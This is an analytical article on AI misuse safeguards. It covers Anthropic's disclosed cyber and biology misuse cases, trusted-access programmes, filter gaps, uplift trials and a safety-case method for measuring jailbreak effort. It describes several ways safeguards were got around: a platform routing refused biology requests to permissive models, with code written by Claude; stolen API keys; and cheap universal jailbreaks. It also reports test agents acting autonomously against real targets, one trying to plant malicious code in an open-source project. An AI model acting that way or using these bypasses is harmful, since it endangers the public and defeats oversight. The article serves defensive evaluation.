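Anthropic says it detected and banned accounts in several of these cases, but for most it doesn't say whether a live filter, later monitoring or an outside tip first revealed the activity. Several of the attackers had stolen large amounts of data before Anthropic intervened, so the filters didn't stop those operations in time.

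The attackers mostly relied on familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Claude made them faster by writing tools, searching networks and sorting stolen data. Much of that work resembles ordinary programming and administration, so a filter that looks for advanced exploits could miss a large part of it. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so Claude acting autonomously isn't a reliable sign of danger.

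Stolen accounts make monitoring harder. The activist worked for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. To a system that assesses users by their history, this would have looked like some unusual traffic from a legitimate customer.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Effective filters could explain this, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about a quarter of the period. Attackers may also have chosen cheaper models or gone undetected.

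### Five cases in biology

Anthropic also described five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It knew of no other private company that had previously published such evidence about its own platform. Anthropic did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, and did not claim that any of the researchers intended harm.

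| Research | What the filters did | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the initial requests | The filter raised the alarm and staff investigated |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Not stated |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Did not block it | Not stated |
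| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them | Mostly let it through, by design | Not stated |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Mostly let it through, by design | Not stated |

The chikungunya case is the clearest success for a filter. In May 2026, the filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. Staff then discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared its findings with other AI companies and governments, and helped take down the networks that the platform used.

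The operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed it so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planning experiments and analysing data. Anthropic says that its filters reliably block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model would have given. This is some of the best public evidence that a filter can reduce uplift in real use, although the estimate is Anthropic's own and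 the filter did not end the project.

In the orthopoxvirus case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The customer had reached Claude through a reseller that served more than a dozen people. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that biology questions trigger a fallback on Fable 5 but not on Opus 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. Fable 5's stricter filter might not have prevented this help, since Fable 5 sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5.

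Anthropic banned the venom researcher's account in May for using Claude from an unsupported region. It cited the same regional policy when it banned the accounts in the toxin case. An attacker in a supported region would not have broken that policy. The filter had let most of the work through because Anthropic designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were studying new molecules.

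News coverage can blur these differences. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports the company's statement that it blocked each of the malicious activities it identified. In the chikungunya case, a filter blocked the first requests before Claude could help, but in the other four cases, "blocked" mostly means that Anthropic closed accounts after Claude had given some assistance.

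### Telling legitimate from hostile research

The orthopoxvirus application proposed to remove a gene and confirm that the virus became weaker. The result could help someone make a safer virus for a vaccine, but it could also show someone which gene to keep or strengthen to help a virus evade immunity.

A project's stated purpose may not be enough to distinguish legitimate work from misuse. The venom project's stated aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but its catalogue also covered molecules that could cause paralysis. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That is suspicious, although researchers can have innocent reasons for secrecy, such as protecting unpublished results.

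Researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of these scientists had honestly described the purpose of the work to a model, the description would have been wrong.

Anthropic therefore looks at who is doing the research as well as what they ask. The chikungunya application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, which partly prompted the investigation. But institutional links alone are weak evidence. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, most of the roughly 35 separate research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

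Anthropic concluded that filters can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in these areas, and that the only safe way to offer its models' best biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the first claim well but the second less so, because a scientist with genuine credentials and a respectable employer might pass the checks and still be working on a weapon.

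Somebody also has to decide which scientists and institutions to trust. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. In the biology cases, for example, Anthropic closed the accounts of working scientists without claiming that they meant any harm.

### Misuse that nobody sees

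Developers can count only the misuse they detect. If *M* is the true number of cases and *d* is the share the developer detects, the expected count is *Md*. If a company reports nine cases in a year, there were about ten if it detects 90% of all cases, and about 900 if it detects 1%.

The count can also fall either because a strong filter leads attackers to use another model, as the chikungunya platform did, or because the filter fails to recognise attacks. Without an independent estimate of *d*, nobody can tell which of these explains a low count. Similarly, a rise could come from more misuse or from better detection.

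Investigations that start with a filter's alarm can't solve this problem, because they find only people who asked for something the filter recognised, and other activity connected with those people. The chikungunya investigation exposed a whole platform this way, but a similar platform whose customers asked only harmless-looking questions might never have set off an alarm.

Outside tips can reveal misuse that a developer's own systems missed. Anthropic's threat report includes one such case, though it concerns propaganda rather than weapons or cyberattacks. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to an account producing pro-Russian material in the Central African Republic. If Anthropic stated how it found every case, readers could at least see how often it depended on outsiders.

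Investigators also need records. The chikungunya platform hid its content by using a service that kept no customer data. In September, Anthropic exempted eligible business customers from its 30-day storage rule until a new system was ready. Under the new system, customers will store the records in their own cloud accounts and, by default, do any human review themselves.

Anthropic says this will protect customers' privacy and still be highly effective against misuse. Much will then depend on how carefully customers review their own employees' and users' activity. If nobody keeps records, a live filter can still block a request, but investigators may be unable to discover one that it missed.

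## Use that the filters do not cover

A filter can stop only the requests that pass through it. Let *c* be the share of harmful requests that a filter checks and *m* the share of those that it misses. If the model itself refuses nothing, the share of harmful requests that get an answer is

(1 − *c*) + *cm*.

With 95% coverage and a 1% miss rate, about 6% of harmful requests get an answer. A perfect filter would only lower that to 5%. The true figure could be much higher, because an attacker who finds an unfiltered route can send every request through it.

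Developers loosen or remove filters on purpose for some customers and testers. Anthropic also left its biology filters off for one large group of users for almost a year without noticing.

### Trusted access in cybersecurity

In April 2026 OpenAI began to rely less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they completed verification checks.

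OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says Daybreak Blue gives access to general-purpose models for authorised defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches, with some safeguards still in place. Daybreak Red adds offensive work, such as simulated attacks.

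The most capable model in the programme is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November to a select group of Red customers. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be better at security work and to refuse fewer dual-use requests (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux exploits could give someone with an ordinary account full control of a machine, so a dishonest customer could do a lot of damage.

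According to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), OpenAI requires Red organisations to use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication, and to get additional approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The login rules make a stolen password much less useful, but they can't show what an authorised employee intends to do.

Some protection remains after approval. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set, and it lists misuse detection and the blocking of high-risk activity among its measures. Scope training helps keep the model out of systems it has no permission to test, but it helps less if the customer lies about which systems those are.

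Anthropic's equivalent is Mythos, the version of Fable with looser safeguards. In the summer Anthropic offered it by invitation through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report by the security blog ai.rud.is. By November organisations could apply for access. Fewer filters apply to Mythos customers' requests, so a test of Fable's full set doesn't show how well those requests are filtered.

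Shao reports that Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders a frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. For those users, a good score for Google's probes is irrelevant, and safety depends on the vetting and whatever monitoring Google keeps.

### Trusted access in biology

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind series, which now includes GPT-Rosalind-6, is for vetted biologists. Scientists, research institutes and government partners qualified for the previous version if they were working on beneficial uses and had strong security and governance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026). In September, OpenAI opened the series to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

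Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, only approved users get access to the model, and a subscription alone is not enough. Organisations with a business contract can apply, and academic labs at US universities have a separate route. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company has also opened the model to selected US government and allied partners and invites trusted developers to use it to build defences against pandemics.

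The model's uses include planning experiments and troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI restricts some of that troubleshooting for general users because it thinks an attacker would need such help repeatedly. Trusted access therefore gives approved scientists help that the filters are meant to block, so vetting users has to prevent misuse in place of the filters.

Anthropic has disclosed exemptions from its filters, including one for up to 10,000 people at a single life sciences company. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse such access. A group of 10,000 would then have about a 63% chance of including at least one such person. For exempt users, Anthropic depends on the customer's own hiring, supervision and laboratory security, which jailbreak tests don't measure.

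An outsider might also try to hijack an exempt AI agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. The argument, according to ai.rud.is, is that people already have a strong financial motive to hijack such agents for free computing, yet no significant operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence about a single patient attacker, who would need far fewer answers than a business reselling stolen computing and would be harder to notice.

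### Testing with the filters off

Developers also remove filters so that testers can measure what a model can do. In late July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access deliberately enabled. According to ai.rud.is, agents acted autonomously against real targets in ten of the runs. They took 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters disabled. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

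AISI's staff meant no harm, so no identity check could have prevented this. Trusted access protects against bad users, but here the danger came from what the model did on its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says Anthropic has asked outside testers to agree to a list of precautions before they work with unreleased models whose cyber protections are weakened. Anthropic is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

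### Eleven months without biology filters

Anthropic uses contractors, reached through outside vendors and special platforms, to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, based on the August risk report, that the company's biology filters did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first released a model with them, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

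The cause was a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged. An engineer watching the usual records would have seen no alarms, just as if every user had been harmless.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical training who want to make a known type of weapon. It added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

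Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could later have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
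| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few of the conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is good evidence against large numbers of contractors openly asking for weapons. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, who matter most because Anthropic had named red-teaming as the job an attacker could have taken. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If none of the 30 was concerning, then by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the 378, or roughly 38 transcripts, could still be concerning.

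The short conversations are also only partly reassuring, because someone could spread a project over many of them. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, far more than the dozens of queries that Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need. Sonnet 5 also seems to have flagged a narrower class of content than a live filter blocks. Anthropic's January 2026 design refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and at that rate it would have blocked about 66,500 of the 133 million exchanges. The 1,197 flagged transcripts are few by comparison, even if each contained many exchanges.

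### Why Anthropic expects other gaps

Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, whose rating it later revised, so nobody was likely to test the filters there.

A made-up example shows why one discovery should change the estimate. Suppose Anthropic had thought its checks were equally likely to be good, with a 10% chance of missing a gap like this for eleven months, or poor, with a 70% chance. Once the gap has gone unnoticed for that long, the odds are seven to one that the checks were poor, and poor checks have probably missed other things.

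In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz agreed that this was the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers did not cover, rather than a jailbreak. Bug bounties are a poor way to find such gaps, because participants attack the filtered service that the developer gives them.

The Next Web notes that Anthropic published the failure partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problem, and that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The rivals may have no such gaps, may not have found them, or may have found some and not disclosed them.

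### The stolen key

Contractors also deliberately obtained unfiltered access. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, which had no biology filters when accessed this way.

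Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two of them, so the fast response is little evidence of how quickly the company would have found the problem without the tip. The contractors got no customer data and did not get the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz also thought it unlikely that anyone had used the access for biological weapons. His main worry was that someone might have used the answers to train another model.

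### Checking every route

In one published check that can find missing filters, Anthropic regularly compares what its own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds block when they get identical test prompts. If one platform answers a prompt that the others block, its filter is probably missing, out of date or wrongly configured.

The check takes only a few prompts because it tests whether a filter is running, not how accurate it is. Suppose a working filter blocks 95% of a set of obviously harmful test prompts. If its misses are independent, the chance that it lets through three in a row is about one in 8,000, so three answers in a row are strong evidence that no filter is running. By comparison, showing that a filter's miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

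The hard part is knowing where to send the test prompts. A developer with three platforms, five models and four types of account has 60 combinations to test, and it must also know about the routes that nobody thinks of as products. The prompts also have to take exactly the same route as users' requests. Throughout the contractor gap, a prompt sent from an ordinary customer account would have reached a working filter, because only the contractors' traffic carried the faulty flag. Comparing Anthropic's platform with Amazon's and Google's would also have missed the gap, because the results from all three would have matched.

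If Anthropic had run a daily test from a contractor's account, it would probably have found the gap within a day or so of it opening. The same test would not have revealed the stolen key, because a developer can't test a route it doesn't know about.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model themselves, so their requests don't pass through the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. The developer can include a filter with the download, but users can leave it out. The developer also can't close a user's account or withdraw copies that people already have.

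This limits how much harm any one company can avert with a filter. Let *a* be an attacker's chance of success with the company's model unfiltered, and *b* the chance with the best alternative that the attacker can use freely. If the filter fails against a share *m* of attackers, it lowers the average chance of success by

(1 − *m*)(*a* − *b*).

Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 10% with the company's model, 6% with a downloadable one and 2% with no model. A filter that stops 95% of attackers from using the company's model lowers the overall chance by 3.8 percentage points, and a perfect filter lowers it by 4. Neither can lower it to 2%, because blocked attackers can still use the downloadable model. If a better downloadable model raises the 6% to 8%, even a perfect filter lowers the chance by only 2 points.

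Someone blocked by one service's filters could also switch to a rival service with weak protection. FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 at $58. xAI could still add stronger filters to its service.

People disagree about how far behind the freely available models are. One writer, on the blog ai.rud.is, considers the Chinese model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5 and complains that it can "roam free" while Anthropic restricts its own model to invited users. But another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed US models in the British and American institutes' cyber assessment. The gap also depends on the task, since Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report.

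Other developers can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The new model may acquire some of the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the new model at coding, cyberattack or biology tasks. To make the transcripts less useful, Anthropic shows users only summaries of its model's reasoning and rewrites some of the text the model produces between steps. In the company's tests, these measures clearly reduced what the new model gained in coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust".

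Someone who stole a model's weights could use all of its abilities without a filter. Anthropic designed its current security to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable governments, and it says no leading developer can. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the easier ways of getting unfiltered answers, so strengthening the filters slightly increases the need for better security against theft.

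Filtering can still give defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. If Linux's maintainers fix the 588 newly discovered flaws during that period, a downloadable model that can find them a year later will be much less useful for attacking systems with the fixes installed. The same delay gives less protection against biological attacks, because a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

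## From test results to an estimate of risk

Suppose a test shows that skilled people need a week to defeat a filter. Estimating how much harm the filter averts also requires knowing how many people would try to cause the harm, how far the model would take them, what they could do without it, and whether a week of extra work would make them fail or give up. Controlled trials can measure how much a model helps, but estimating the rest requires assumptions about how attackers behave. A hypothetical safety case published in 2025 sets out these assumptions in detail.

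### Trials of planning

Anthropic ran a controlled uplift trial with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold gain.

These are marks for written plans, not probabilities of success. A plan could score 63% and still lack an essential step, which would make the whole project fail.

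*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that Amazon ran on a model before release. The trial had 527 non-expert participants, of whom 139 planned biological attacks on paper. One group had the model from the start, a second had only the internet, and a third wrote a plan using the internet, then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model's help.

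The team called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared both among people who started with the model and among those who used it to revise. Results for radiological weapons met this standard, but those for biological weapons did not. Experts nevertheless rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans it had helped with, so a model can apparently give good instruction without making a novice's plan much better. Because the standard is strict, the biology result doesn't rule out a smaller gain.

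Anthropic and Amazon tested different models with different tasks and marking schemes, so their results don't contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. It also recommends measuring uplift separately for different kinds of attacker. A state programme may gain proportionally less from a model than a lone novice, but a modest gain could matter more because the programme already has specialists and equipment.

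### Trials in the laboratory

Models can help novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes tests of 57 biology novices, 47 of whom had some other scientific or technical background. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as those without. But a weapon also requires laboratory work, where the measured gains are much smaller.

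*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks representing the work of producing a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

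Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models did seem to help with parts of the work, since people who had them did better on four of the five tasks and got further at nearly every intermediate step. In an analysis not planned in advance, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with no effect.

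So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they lacked practical skills that are hard to learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, concluded that wrong advice from the models was also to blame. On one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. The models of 2026 no longer make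 several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that laboratory inexperience is a weak defence in any case. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* more cautiously says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. It recommends running them every six months and piloting new designs for testing experts.

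### The most that a filter could avert

Anthropic and Hong et al. tested models without filters, so their results include the whole gain that a filter could prevent. An imperfect filter would prevent only part of it. In Anthropic's trial, a filter could have lowered the average score by at most 38 points, from 63% with the model to the 25% people scored without it.

In the laboratory trial, people with models completed the core tasks slightly less often than people without them, so there was no measured gain for a filter to remove. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models was 6.6% and the models multiplied it by 2.62, about 17% of people with models would complete the tasks, and a perfect filter would lower that by about 11 percentage points.

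This upper bound applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. With a better model or more skill, users could gain more, and a filter could then prevent more. But a blocked user may turn to a fallback model or another company's model, and then the filter prevents less than the trial suggests.

A trial can allow for this by using another AI model as the baseline. Reflection, an AI company, describes a small trial of this kind in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It gave ten novices a pre-launch version of Beam and ten others Kimi K3. Each person had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero. When almost everyone scores zero, a trial can't show which model helps more, and Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant.

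None of these trials randomly assigned people to use the same model with or without filters. Amazon came closest by running a follow-up test after it had trained its model to resist the kinds of misuse where the trial had found uplift and updated its content moderation system. Gupta and colleagues report that the model fell below all the thresholds in that test, but they give no figures. Amazon changed the model and the moderation system together, so the result doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

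Even a direct comparison could mislead, because novices who spend a few hours with a filtered model probably won't find a jailbreak. That would make the filter look stronger than it would be against someone who had months to look for a jailbreak or could buy one. It may be better to measure uplift without the safeguards, measure separately how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and then combine the two results.

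### Measuring the effort to evade the safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) takes this approach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. AISI, whose staff helped write the paper, presents it as one way, but not the only way, to use safeguard test results in making decisions.

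The case covers novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice counts as making an attempt after spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route. The assistant's safeguards include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, a jailbreak bounty and frequent retraining to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

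Experts write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates the time they spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests they got answered.

Account bans would interrupt this test constantly, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their results. To set the penalty, a separate team tries to get around the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods the team can't use.

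In normal use, the developer retrains its systems on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red-teamer with a good jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in that time, but experts judge that a real novice couldn't use more than three answers a day. So during the test, the developer also retrains after every three successful requests.

Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the test period. It could stop there in a clear case, such as when jailbreaking the assistant would take a novice more time than the assistant would save, because the novice would then have little reason to try.

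### From effort to risk

Less clear cases require a calculation. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. Let *n*(*t*) be the chance of success after time *t* with no assistant, *u*(*t*) the chance with an unguarded assistant, and *s*(*t*) the chance with a safeguarded one. The annual risk that the safeguarded assistant adds is

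*aD* ∫ [*s*(*t*) − *n*(*t*)]*f*(*t*) d*t*.

Experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f*(*t*) and *n*(*t*). They also estimate *u*(*t*), with the help of tests of what the assistant can do. The developer then works out *s*(*t*) from *u*(*t*) and the red-team results. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a day to the unguarded assistant, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With the safeguards on, the attacker makes the same requests but also spends *E*(*r*) days getting past the safeguards. Therefore

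*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*).

In this model, an attacker who persists reaches the same chance of success, but later, so the safeguards reduce risk only because some attackers give up first. How much they reduce it depends on the attackers' patience as well as on the filter. A short delay could prevent a lot if many attackers are close to giving up, but even a long delay prevents little if most would persist for much longer than the project requires.

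The developer sets a limit on the added risk in advance, and doesn't release the assistant if the risk exceeds it. Clymer and colleagues don't specify the limit or the measure of harm, but mention expected deaths per year and financial damage as possible measures.

### Updating the estimate after release

Once the assistant is public, many more people can look for jailbreaks and share them. The developer therefore keeps paying red-teamers, lets them search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, and feeds their results back into the risk model. If the risk model predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

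To check whether a one-month response time is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. The risk rose quickly and eventually levelled off, but in their published example it took three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responded within one month would have kept the risk below it. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary, and the three months depend on the inputs they chose.

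The finished safety case arranges all this as a set of claims, each with its evidence.

| Main claim | Evidence the developer would offer |
|---|---|
| The assistant could push the risk over the limit only by helping novices along the chosen route | Experts' judgement of tests of the assistant's abilities |
| The red-team test doesn't overstate the strength of the safeguards | Skilled, well-paid red-teamers with at least the resources of a novice; experts' judgement that the requests are representative |
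| The calculation doesn't understate the risk | Experts' judgement of the inputs and assumptions |
| The developer will correct problems within a month | Its written procedures |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Its written procedures; no outsider seems both willing and able to remove them |

### Guessed inputs

Nobody knows how many people would try to make a biological weapon in a given year, and the calculated risk is proportional to that number. If the experts' guess is ten times too low, the calculated risk will also be ten times too low.

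Some useful results don't depend on it. The share of the unguarded assistant's added risk that the safeguards remove is

∫ [*u*(*t*) − *s*(*t*)]*f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ [*u*(*t*) − *n*(*t*)]*f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer could use this share to compare two filters without estimating the number of attempts or the damage per success, because both cancel out. But the developer needs both estimates to decide whether the remaining risk is below a fixed limit.

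The laboratory trial gives some idea of how well experts can estimate the other inputs. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey conducted before the trial's results were known. It covered 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

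The forecasters predicted nearly twice the actual completion rate without models. They also expected models to more than double the completion rate, but the trial found no increase. Chance may explain part of the second error. People who estimate how many terrorists will make an attempt, and how long they will keep trying, have much less information than these forecasters, who were predicting the outcome of a defined experiment.

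*Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes another method that combines many expert estimates. One reader of the paper thought it would be more informative to ask experts directly how much damage they expected, and doubted that such a calculation could capture how people respond to events. For example, the number of attacks might soar if they became very profitable, and defenders might improve their defences as their losses grew. The objection also applies to the example safety case, because it assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. But separate estimates let two experts who disagree about the total find out which input they disagree about, and sometimes run a trial to settle it.

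Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think such a model is generally more helpful than none. They think a developer can allow for the uncertainty by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. But they warn that if every input is pessimistic, the model will raise false alarms and lead to restrictions that the real risk doesn't justify.

### Red-teamers in place of attackers

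The red-team results are useful only if real attackers would do no better. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people for their skill at evading safeguards, paying them bonuses for success and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. They would also exclude anyone with shares in the company, who might want the assistant to pass the test. Red-teamers may tackle the requests in any order, even though a real attacker would need the answers in a useful order.

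These precautions are sensible, but they only show that red-teamers are more competent *on average* than individual novices. A large public will include a few people who are much better at jailbreaking than the average novice, and perhaps better than anyone on the team. Participants in one of Anthropic's bounties missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the same design. Clymer and colleagues respond by continuing the red-teaming after release and opening it to the public through a bounty, so that someone who finds a jailbreak the team missed may report it for the reward.

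The model also assumes that attackers will ask a safeguarded assistant for the same things they would ask an unguarded one for. A real attacker might ask it only the questions that look innocent and take the rest to another AI model. The red-team rules partly account for this, because red-teamers can split up a request, reword it and use other AI models.

The restriction to novices is harder to defend. The users in all five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were researchers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also points out that insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective against them. A developer using this safety case would need separate evidence that its assistant doesn't add much risk by helping such people.

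### Jailbreaks that spread

Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can copy it in minutes, so *E*(*r*) falls almost to zero for every attacker at once.

The simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak is meant to deal with this. It assumes the worst about the safeguards, but it also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. News that a leading model now answers anything might attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

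The timing is another weakness. In the simulation, the three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month grace period starts only when the developer recognises the problem. If a small group keeps a jailbreak to itself, the developer may not find out in time. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer look for jailbreaks on black markets and buy them if the price falls to what a novice might pay, but that works only for jailbreaks that are for sale.

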